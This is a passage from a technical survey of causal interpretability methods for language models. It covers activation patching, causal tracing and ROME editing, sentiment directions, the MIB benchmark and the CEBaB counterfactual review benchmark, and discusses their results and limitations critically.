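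To measure indirect effects, Finlayson and colleagues overwrote one neuron at a time and averaged the largest 5% of effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects in GPT-2 grew towards the last layer. When even a single adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the word embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, while XLNet showed only the second, whatever the sentence structure.

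Part of this contrast may come from where they overwrote the neurons. Suppose they did so at the subject, as Vig and colleagues had at the profession. GPT-2 predicts the next word from its representation of the last word. If the subject is the last word, its final-layer neurons directly affect the prediction. If an adverb follows, no later layer remains to carry information from the subject to the adverb, so the final-layer effect has to be zero even if there is only one mechanism. XLNet predicts from a separate placeholder position, which would explain why its effects always vanish in the last layer. The peak in the upper-middle layers is better evidence, because the setup does not guarantee it.

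The most important neurons also overlapped more between similar sentence structures. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, the overlaps resembled a table of similarities that the researchers had drawn up from linguistic features. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a similar finding for large language models. The 2021 results for attention heads were not consistent, and according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal studies have still largely left open how far different constructions share attention heads.

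### Models trained to be less biased

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) examined how gender debiasing changes GPT2-small internally. They compared training the model on text with gendered words swapped to balance the genders against using stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments.

The total effect for professions fell from 2.87 in the original model to 2.05 with swapped words and 1.86 with dropout. Fine-tuning on toxic comments alone lowered it to 0.12, which means that replacing a profession such as "engineer" with "woman" raised the odds of "she" over "he" by only 12% on average. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as a further reduction in bias. However, a working language model should make "she" much more likely than "he" after "woman", so fine-tuning may have damaged the model's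 ability to predict the next word.

There are other reasons to doubt the results. The original model's effect was 3.96 for stereotypically male professions and 30.23 for female ones, so the overall figure of 2.87 cannot be an average of the two. Vig and colleagues had measured 112.28 for GPT2-small, also using 169 professions but with 17 templates instead of four. On another bias test, CrowS-Pairs, dropout made GPT-2 slightly more biased.

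The largest indirect effects were in neurons in the first two layers, including the word embeddings, and these neurons also changed most after fine-tuning. As in the earlier study, a one-word edit can only reach the model through the embeddings, so a strong effect there is not necessarily specific to gender.

The strongest attention heads were in layer 0 of the original GPT-2, layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped words, and layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Training may have moved the effect, but the ranking may also be unstable. Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads of the original model in layers 4 and 5, using sentences from the same Winobias collection.

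### Causal tracing

In *causal tracing*, a version of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the second input is a damaged copy of the first. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
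3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the effects are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The second formula is a natural indirect effect, with the restored hidden state as the mediator.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. Several states on the same path can each recover much of the effect, so their individual effects can add up to more than the total, and those of the rest of the network are not limited to the remaining 9.9 points.

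At the same token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward modules (MLPs), which process each token separately, and at 1.6 points for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring an early hidden state no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

The total effect in causal tracing measures how much the prediction depends on recognising the subject at all. It is not a causal concept effect, because adding noise does not change a concept from one value to another.

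### Locating a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used their results to design ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

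The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's success varied little between layers, so there was little variation to explain. On average, it achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task used the same noisy subject as the tracing.

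Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where information passes during a run, which may differ from where an edit can change the answer. An edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. A large indirect effect therefore shows that a component carries an effect, but changes elsewhere may alter the output just as well. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, and it helped to identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit.

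### The choice of corruption and measure

Researchers can produce the second run by adding noise or changing a word, and some instead set a component to zero or to its average value. The choice affects what an experiment measures. Noise destroys all the information about the Space Needle, while replacing the name with "The Eiffel Tower" keeps the information that the subject is a famous tower, so patching isolates what differs between the two. Using a real second text has the further advantage that the patched component takes a value it has on some actual input. Meng and colleagues report that their results held under different kinds of noise.

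Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined metrics and methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They recommend measuring the logit difference, according to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who adopted it for their benchmark *MIB*. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

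The choice between probabilities and logit differences can change the result a great deal. In GPT-J, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 with the clean subject and 0.001 with the noisy one. Suppose that restoring one state raises it to 0.03 and that only one other answer is possible. The state recovers 3% of the total effect measured in probabilities, but 37% measured in logit differences, because the odds of "Seattle" rise about thirtyfold. Both figures are correct, but a ranking by probability could miss components that contribute early to a correct answer.

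### A direction for sentiment

If a concept is spread over many neurons, patching them one by one will show little. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) instead looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They started with made-up reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled in with either positive or negative words.

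They used five methods to find the direction from the hidden states at the adjective:

- Mean difference subtracts the average negative state from the average positive one.
- K-means sorts the states into two clusters without labels and takes the line between their centres.
- Logistic regression uses the weights of a linear classifier.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most.
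- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT2-small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical. To test them, the researchers patched only the part of the hidden state along the direction. If *w* is a direction of length 1, *h* the current state and *h′* the state from a text with the opposite sentiment, the new state is

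$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (w^\top h' - w^\top h)\, w$$

The researchers then tested the directions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real movie reviews. They paired positive and negative phrases that had the same number of tokens but did not have to be edited versions of each other. The table gives the percentage of predictions that patching reversed in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the best layer for each method.

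| Direction | Made-up reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

They also removed the DAS direction from every token and layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They tested only real reviews that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance.

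Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, even though commas carry no sentiment themselves. The model apparently stores a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it and uses it later. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, patching the commas reduced the logit difference by 37%, about as much as patching the phrases before them (38%). When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, patching the full stop had a 15% larger effect than patching the phrase.

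Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might combine several more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up on this by examining whether the way sentiment is used changes its representation. It uses pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment.

### Directions that the model does not normally use

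Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can be misleading. The output may change as if the concept had changed, even though the model does not normally use that direction for the concept.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for good food and −1 for bad food, but no later layer uses it. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every ordinary review. The state is therefore (1, 0) for good food and (−1, 0) for bad food, and the difference doesn't affect the output.

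The diagonal direction gives equal weight to the two numbers. Patching the bad review along this direction with the value from the good one changes its state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1. A researcher could conclude that the direction carries food quality to the output, even though patching the whole state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

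Makelov and colleagues call the route from the second number to the output a "dormant parallel pathway". They argue that showing the model uses a particular direction requires additional evidence, but they do not reject patching along directions.

DAS is especially prone to this problem because it searches for any direction that changes the output. Tigges and colleagues knew that it might overfit or create abnormal states, so they included the simpler methods as a check. Those methods also changed the output, which supports a causal role for sentiment. But they reversed only 12% to 17% of the predictions on real reviews, compared with 53.5% for DAS, so the DAS figure is less certain. With three dimensions instead of one, DAS's success on real reviews fell to 39.4%, which suggests that it can overfit the made-up reviews.

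### What should count as a mediator

Every result so far depends on the parts into which researchers divided the model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises the field by this choice and by the methods for searching among the candidates. There is no agreed best unit:

- **A neuron** needs no training to identify, but it may combine several concepts, like the second number in the INLP example, which added service and food together.
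- **An attention head** is easier to search for because there are far fewer of them, but it is also a coarser unit.
- **A direction** can combine many neurons, as the second number minus the first does for food in that example. Finding it usually takes labelled examples, and the search can end in a dormant pathway.
- **A learned feature** comes from a network such as a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to rebuild each hidden state from a few of many possible directions. Researchers must then work out what each feature represents.

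*The Quest for the Right Mediator* recommends looking for new mediators, including nonlinear ones, that are easier for people to interpret and take less compute to find. It also calls for standard tests that compare different types of mediators.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues provided such a test in 2025 with MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers models from GPT2-small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and has two tracks.

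The first track is about circuits, meaning subsets of a model's components and connections that are enough to perform a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, the researchers patch everything outside it with values from a second text and see how much of the original behaviour survives. They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

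$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference between the two texts' correct answers, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model.

The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve and rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits that do better than the full model. If faithfulness were 1.2 for half the range and 0.8 for the other, CPR would be 1.0, but CMD would be 0.2.

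The table gives some CMD scores, where lower is better. The "names" task is the one about Mary and John. Attribution patching estimates indirect effects from gradients, so it does not need a separate run for every connection. The version with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several steps between the two inputs.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
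|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Whole components with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes (not causal) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

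Attribution patching of connections with integrated gradients did best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching often did worse than its approximations. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so the researchers used fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, and separate effects may not add up, as with GPT-2's neurons in 2020.

Circuits also scored better when the search used values from a second text instead of average values. With attribution patching, GPT-2's scores on the names task were 0.03 with a second text and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better. The test also patches in values from a second text, so this result is not independent evidence for using one in the search.

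The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers propose a simple algorithm for the task and change one of its variables. They then patch the matching part of the model and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one and returns 42. Replacing that one with the zero carried in 30 + 47 makes the algorithm return 32, and the patched model should return 32 too.

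The next table shows how often they agreed, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For neurons and autoencoder features, a further training step determined which ones to patch.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
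| Position of the answer, easy science questions | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Carried digit | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Country of a city | Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS usually scored best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders generally did no better than ordinary neurons. The carried digit was hard to find, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent it, or may represent it nonlinearly. These scores do not rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues described, because activating a dormant pathway can also produce the expected answer.

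MIB has since become a common test for new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on it, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the search for circuits. Nonlinear methods located variables substantially better, which supports the call for mediators other than directions. However, a more flexible method may also have more ways to find a dormant pathway.

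*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using neurons as the units of circuit analysis and tests RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on MIB's circuit track with Llama 3.1. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as MIB test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone can explain what those components do. It proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt such explanations.

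## 2022: the CEBaB benchmark

MIB tests whether a method finds the right parts of a model. A method that estimates concept effects must also get their direction and size right, and checking this requires texts in which one concept has changed. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on CausaLM, released CEBaB, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, which combines real reviews with counterfactuals written by people. They used it to test six existing methods, most of which did not beat a simple baseline.

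### How people edited the reviews

The researchers started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and rewrote the text as if only that aspect of the meal had been different. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or, if the review gives no opinion on it, unknown. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Workers earned 25 cents per edit, so the editing alone cost about $3,200.

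The toy review about the lobster and the waiter shows how this works. A question mark stands for unknown.

| Goal | Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Noise | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | + | + | − | ? | 4 |
| Food − | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | − | + | − | ? | 2 |
| Food ? | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | ? | + | − | ? | 3 |
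| Service + | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | + | + | + | ? | 5 |
| Service ? | Excellent lobster and decor. | + | + | ? | ? | 5 |
| Noise − | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | + | + | − | − | 3 |

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect. The original forms a pair with every edit in the table. The two food edits also form a pair, because one describes bad food and the other doesn't mention food. CEBaB has 9,768 edit pairs, and in 39% of them the aspect is positive in one text and negative in the other.

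Five workers labelled each aspect, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. A label or rating is the majority one if at least three of the five workers chose it. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal. A majority star rating exists for 88% of the texts. In 642 cases, workers judged their own edits despite the researchers' precautions, but leaving out those workers' labels changes only 24 majorities.

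The 99% figure covers only the aspect named in the goal, not whether the rest of the review stayed the same. A random sample of pairs in the appendix includes some in which the rest changed. One text reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and is labeled negative for ambiance. Its partner, which was supposed to leave the ambiance unknown, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The edit changed the diner's opinion of the whole visit, and the rating rose from one star to five. In another pair, the editor replaced a remark that the place is a hotel restaurant with a complaint that it is extremely loud, and the rating fell from three stars to one.

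The researchers measured how many characters the workers had changed, as a share of the longer text. The shares cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, which means many workers rewrote or deleted most of the review. In 176 cases, the data contain two different edits of the same review with the same goal. The ratings in most of these pairs differ by at most one star, which gives an idea of how much the rating depends on how an editor carries out the task.

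### Why there are two training sets

Abraham and colleagues kept each original and its edits together when they divided the data into training, development and test sets. The development and test sets have about 1,700 texts each. If any text in a group had no majority star rating, the whole group went into the training data, so the test set contains only texts whose star rating most raters agreed on.

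The training data come in two versions. The "inclusive" version has all 11,728 remaining texts. It might include the lobster review with both excellent and terrible lobster, so a classifier could learn the effect of food directly from the difference in stars. An explanation method with access to both texts would have the same advantage. In practice, nobody has counterfactual versions of their training data, so the "exclusive" version contains only one text from each group, 1,755 in all. The researchers used the exclusive version in all their experiments and left the inclusive one for future methods that learn from counterfactuals.

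The exclusive set still differs from a natural collection of reviews. A group has between six and seven texts on average, so a random choice from each would pick the original only about 15% of the time, and most of the set should be edited reviews. Editors changed one aspect regardless of the others, which weakens the natural correlation between good food and good service. Methods that ignore confounding therefore probably do better on CEBaB than they would on unedited reviews.

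### The reference effect and three distances

The reference effect for an edit pair is the empirical ICaCE, *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*), with its signs. The explanation method sees only *x* and, depending on the method, some information about the intended change. If *E*(*x*, *c′*) is its estimate of the effect of changing the concept to *c′*, its ICaCE error over a set *D* of edit pairs is

$$\text{ICaCE error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x, c')\big)$$

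Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and reflects both direction and size. Norm difference is the absolute difference between the sizes of the two effects, and ignores direction.

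Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that the reference effect is (−0.4, +0.4), which means that the edit moved 0.4 of the probability from one class to the other. Two estimates can go wrong in very different ways:

| Estimate | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (+0.4, −0.4) | 2 | 1.13 | 0 |

The estimate (−0.2, +0.2) has the right direction but only half the right size. The norm difference is zero for the estimate (+0.4, −0.4) because its size is correct, but it has the opposite direction and implies that better food lowers the rating.

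An estimate of no effect, (0, 0), would have an L2 distance of 0.57 in this case, half that of the estimate with the wrong sign. Across the whole benchmark, a method that always estimated no effect would have an L2 error equal to the average size of the reference effects, so a useful method needs a lower error than that.

### How the tested methods estimate an effect

The baseline, approximate counterfactuals, uses another diner's review in place of the missing text. To estimate the effect of bad food on the lobster review, it picks a random original review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no opinion on noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from its output for the other review. A separate model predicts the aspect labels, because a user would not normally have human labels for a new text.

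CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is the plain comparison of averages that gave 0.54 for the restaurant reviews in the worked example. It gives the same estimate to every review with the same change.

S-Learner comes from research on how treatment effects differ between people. It trains a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the four aspect labels alone, then changes one label and takes the difference between the two predictions. In the worked example, it would give a food effect of about 0.3, because the regression separates the effect of food from that of service. But it always gives the same estimate for two reviews with the same labels, however differently they are worded.

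TCAV, which did badly on the coloured bars in 2019, represents the concept as a direction that separates reviews with an opinion on the food from reviews without one. The original method counts the texts whose class score rises with movement along this direction. To get an estimate for each text, the researchers used the score's sensitivity to that movement instead of the count.

ConceptSHAP is based on Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. Here the players are the four aspects and the payoff is the classifier's output. The original version divides the classifier's accuracy instead, so it too needed adapting.

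CausaLM and INLP remove the concept from the representation, as before. The next table lists what each method uses.

| Method | Model it trains | Access to the explained model | Labels it uses for the text | Controls for confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling baseline | none | outputs only | all aspects (predicted) | no |
| CONEXP | none | outputs only | old and new value of the aspect | no |
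| S-Learner | linear | outputs only | all aspects (predicted) | yes |
| TCAV | linear | weights | none | no |
| ConceptSHAP | linear | weights | none | no |
| INLP | linear | weights | none | no |
| CausaLM | copy of the explained model | training procedure | none | yes |

The last column follows the researchers' own classification, which seems harsh on the baseline. The baseline chooses a review with the same labels for the other three aspects, which is one way of controlling for them.

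### Results for BERT

In the main experiment, the model being explained is a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars, with one class for each number. All figures are averages over five training runs, and lower is better. In the random row, the estimate is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
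| Sampling baseline | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the baseline is best at capturing both direction and magnitude. It has the smallest norm difference by a wide margin and ties with INLP for the lowest cosine distance, since the gap of 0.02 between them is within the variation between training runs. However, S-Learner does better on L2, the only distance that combines direction and magnitude.

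The two methods make different kinds of error. Suppose a classifier gives a review one star with certainty. If the food were better, it would give two, three or four stars, each a third of the time and again with certainty, depending on wording that the labels don't capture. The baseline picks one review with the new labels, so it always gets the size of the change right but gets the number of stars right only a third of the time. Its norm difference is 0 and its average L2 distance is 0.94. S-Learner divides the probability equally between the three ratings, which makes its estimate of the change too small, with a norm difference of 0.26. But its L2 distance is lower, at 0.82 whichever rating is correct.

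None of the L2 results are impressive. TCAV probably returned estimates close to zero, because its L2 error and norm difference are nearly the same and its cosine distance is no better than random. If so, the average reference effect has a size of about 0.8, and a method that always estimated zero effect would have an L2 error of the same size. Only S-Learner has an error clearly below that.

TCAV fails on direction because its concept vector separates reviews that discuss the food from reviews that don't, so it contains little information about whether the food was good. TCAV also gives the same estimate whether the food label changes to negative or to unknown.

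INLP gets the direction of the effect right more often than one might expect of a method that isn't given the concept's new value. If a review praises the food, any change to the food must make it worse or remove it, which usually lowers the rating, and erasing the food from the hidden state usually lowers it too. But INLP's norm difference, which is worse than random, and its L2 error of 0.80 suggest that its estimates were much too small. It had overestimated every effect in the CausaLM experiments, so it does not consistently underestimate or overestimate. The estimates may have been small because INLP's classifiers detected whether the concept was present in the hidden state, not whether it was positive or negative. Erasing the directions they found could leave much of the diner's opinion in place.

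CausaLM was behind the baseline, S-Learner and INLP on both cosine and L2, and about level with random guessing on norm difference.

### Other models and fewer classes

The researchers repeated the test with RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. These are the results for five classes:

| Model | Distance | Baseline | S-Learner | INLP | CausaLM |
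|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | cosine | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| | L2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | norm difference | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 | cosine | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| | L2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | norm difference | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | cosine | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| | L2 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| | norm difference | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

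S-Learner has the lowest L2 error for every model, and the baseline has the lowest or nearly the lowest norm difference. INLP matches the baseline on direction only for BERT and RoBERTa. For GPT-2, INLP's estimates contain no information about direction.

CausaLM's results for the LSTM look like those of a method that finds almost no effect anywhere. The cosine distance is 1.00 in every run, and the L2 error equals the norm difference. On a three-class version of the task, the cosine distance is again 1.00, but CausaLM's L2 error of 0.53 is the lowest of any method, compared with 0.58 for the baseline. Ranking the methods by L2 alone would therefore put CausaLM first, even though it seems to find almost no effect.

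With only two classes, positive and negative, the baseline does much better. Its L2 error for BERT is 0.19, against 0.31 for S-Learner, 0.51 for INLP and 0.57 for CausaLM. A two-class sentiment classifier tends to output probabilities close to 0 or 1, and two reviews with the same aspect labels will usually fall into the same class. But the baseline's cosine distance rises to 0.75, probably because many edits barely change the classifier's output, and the direction of a tiny change is mostly noise.

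### BERT's effects and the human ratings

Because people also rated every text, CEBaB shows how much each aspect affects human ratings. The next table compares the average change in human ratings with the average change in BERT's most probable rating, both in stars.

| Aspect | Negative to positive: BERT | People | Negative to unknown: BERT | People | Positive to unknown: BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
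| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.37 | −0.82 | −1.02 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.45 | −0.53 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.48 | −0.23 | −0.47 |

Abraham and colleagues find the two sets of effects well aligned and infer that BERT has learned the real effects. For changes from negative to positive, the aspects rank in the same order, and food and noise have nearly the same effect on BERT as on people. But the effect of service is 45% larger on BERT than on people, and the effect of ambiance is 37% larger.

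The human figures are too inconsistent to show that BERT gives service too much weight. On a fixed set of reviews, the rating changes from negative to unknown and from unknown to positive must add up to the change from negative to positive. For service, the two steps in the human ratings add up to 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44 stars, but the direct change is 0.98. The discrepancy must arise because each column averages over a different set of review pairs. BERT's figures for service are nearly consistent, at 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34 stars for the two steps and 1.42 for the direct change. When the two steps are added, the human and BERT figures for service differ by only 0.10 stars.

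The human effects also come from the whole dataset, including training groups on which raters disagreed. If the researchers calculated BERT's effects only on test reviews, as seems likely, part of the difference comes from using different reviews.

The ICaCE error does not depend on the human ratings. If rude waiters affected BERT's predictions too much, a good explanation method should report that exaggerated effect.

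### Whether the comparison is fair

CausaLM and INLP can only remove a concept, so they can properly estimate only changes to "unknown". On average, changing a review's opinion of the food from positive to negative lowers BERT's rating by 1.90 stars, while removing a positive opinion lowers it by 0.82. A method that estimated removal perfectly would therefore still be off by 1.08 stars, on average, for a change from positive to negative. If the original review doesn't mention the food, there is nothing to remove, but adding a positive opinion of the food raises the rating.

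The methods are also given different amounts of information. The baseline and S-Learner are given the intended change and predicted labels for all four aspects. CONEXP is given only the old and new values of one aspect, and TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM are given neither value. Abraham and colleagues cite this as one reason the baseline and S-Learner did so well, and suggest extending INLP to use the same information. The results therefore show which method gives the better estimate in practice, provided that aspect labels are available for training the predictor. They are weaker evidence on whether altering a representation works less well than looking for a similar text, because no method that alters a representation was given full information.

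The researchers also suspect that a close connection to the original classifier helps. INLP and the baseline both use that classifier directly, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. The other methods do not support this explanation. TCAV also uses the original classifier but found no direction, while S-Learner replaces the classifier with a regression and had the lowest L2 error.

The setup was less favourable to CausaLM than in the 2021 study. The adversarial part of its training had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, so the pressure to remove the concept was weaker. The encoder also made three passes through the data instead of five. As in 2021, CausaLM controlled only for the most strongly correlated confounder, although each aspect has three potential confounders. It was also designed to estimate average effects, and the researchers removed the averaging to get an estimate for each review. They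 didn't test how well any of the methods estimate average effects, where errors on single reviews can cancel out.

No method could have reached an error of zero, because two editors with the same goal write different texts. The researchers could have used the 176 double edits to estimate the lowest error to expect from any method, by treating one edit as the reference and the other as the estimate. They compared only the human ratings of these edits, so it is unclear how much of the baseline's error of 0.81 is due to the baseline rather than to differences between editors.

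### One kind of text and one kind of counterfactual

CEBaB covers a single task, predicting the overall sentiment of short restaurant reviews, and the classifiers read at most 128 tokens. The task also suits methods that rely on aspect labels. The researchers trained a small network to predict the star rating from BERT's hidden states using only the directions for the four aspects, and it kept more than 90% of the classifier's accuracy above chance. The same was true of the other models. When four labels cover nearly everything that a classifier responds to, a review with the same labels as a counterfactual is a good substitute for it. For a medical note or a job application, four labels would leave out far more, and a matched text could differ in many ways that affect the output.

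The population of reviews is also unusual. 63% of the originals had one or two stars on OpenTable, and the editing then made good and bad food almost equally common. The 1.90-star figure for food therefore may not hold for other collections of reviews.

A group of 183 editors wrote the counterfactuals. Their individual styles seem to be only a minor problem, although a classifier could learn them in training and meet them again in the test set. When the researchers tried to predict which of ten workers had written a text, they succeeded 14% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It is more doubtful that the edits match what the diners would have written. Gat and colleagues call them approximate counterfactuals, and Toker and colleagues argue that scoring against them measures how well a method imitates human editing. There was little else to use, and *MCCE* (2024) still described CEBaB as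 the only dataset its authors knew of with approximate counterfactual texts that people had checked.

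## 2022 to 2024: explanations built from approximate counterfactual texts

Abraham and colleagues called their CEBaB results "starkly negative" and noted that none of the methods they tested had learned from the benchmark's counterfactual training texts. Within a year and a half, several of these researchers had published methods with new colleagues that build explanations from such texts, which only approximate true counterfactuals.

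Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the explained model would respond to an edited review, in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). Gat and colleagues had a language model write the edited review, or trained an encoder to find a similar existing review. For a BERT classifier that predicts one of five star ratings, the lowest L2 error in the original CEBaB study was 0.74. Wu and colleagues' second model reached 0.45, and Gat and colleagues' rewritten reviews gave errors between 0.36 and 0.47.

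### Training a proxy

A Causal Proxy Model starts as a copy of the explained model and learns two tasks. Given a review, it should return the same output as the explained model. Given the same review and a signal that one concept has changed, it should return the output the explained model would give for the edited review. Training requires pairs of texts, but afterwards the proxy needs only the original review and the signal.

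Let *f* be the explained model, whose parameters stay fixed, and *p* the proxy. The first training objective is

$$L_{\text{mimic}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, p(x)\big)$$

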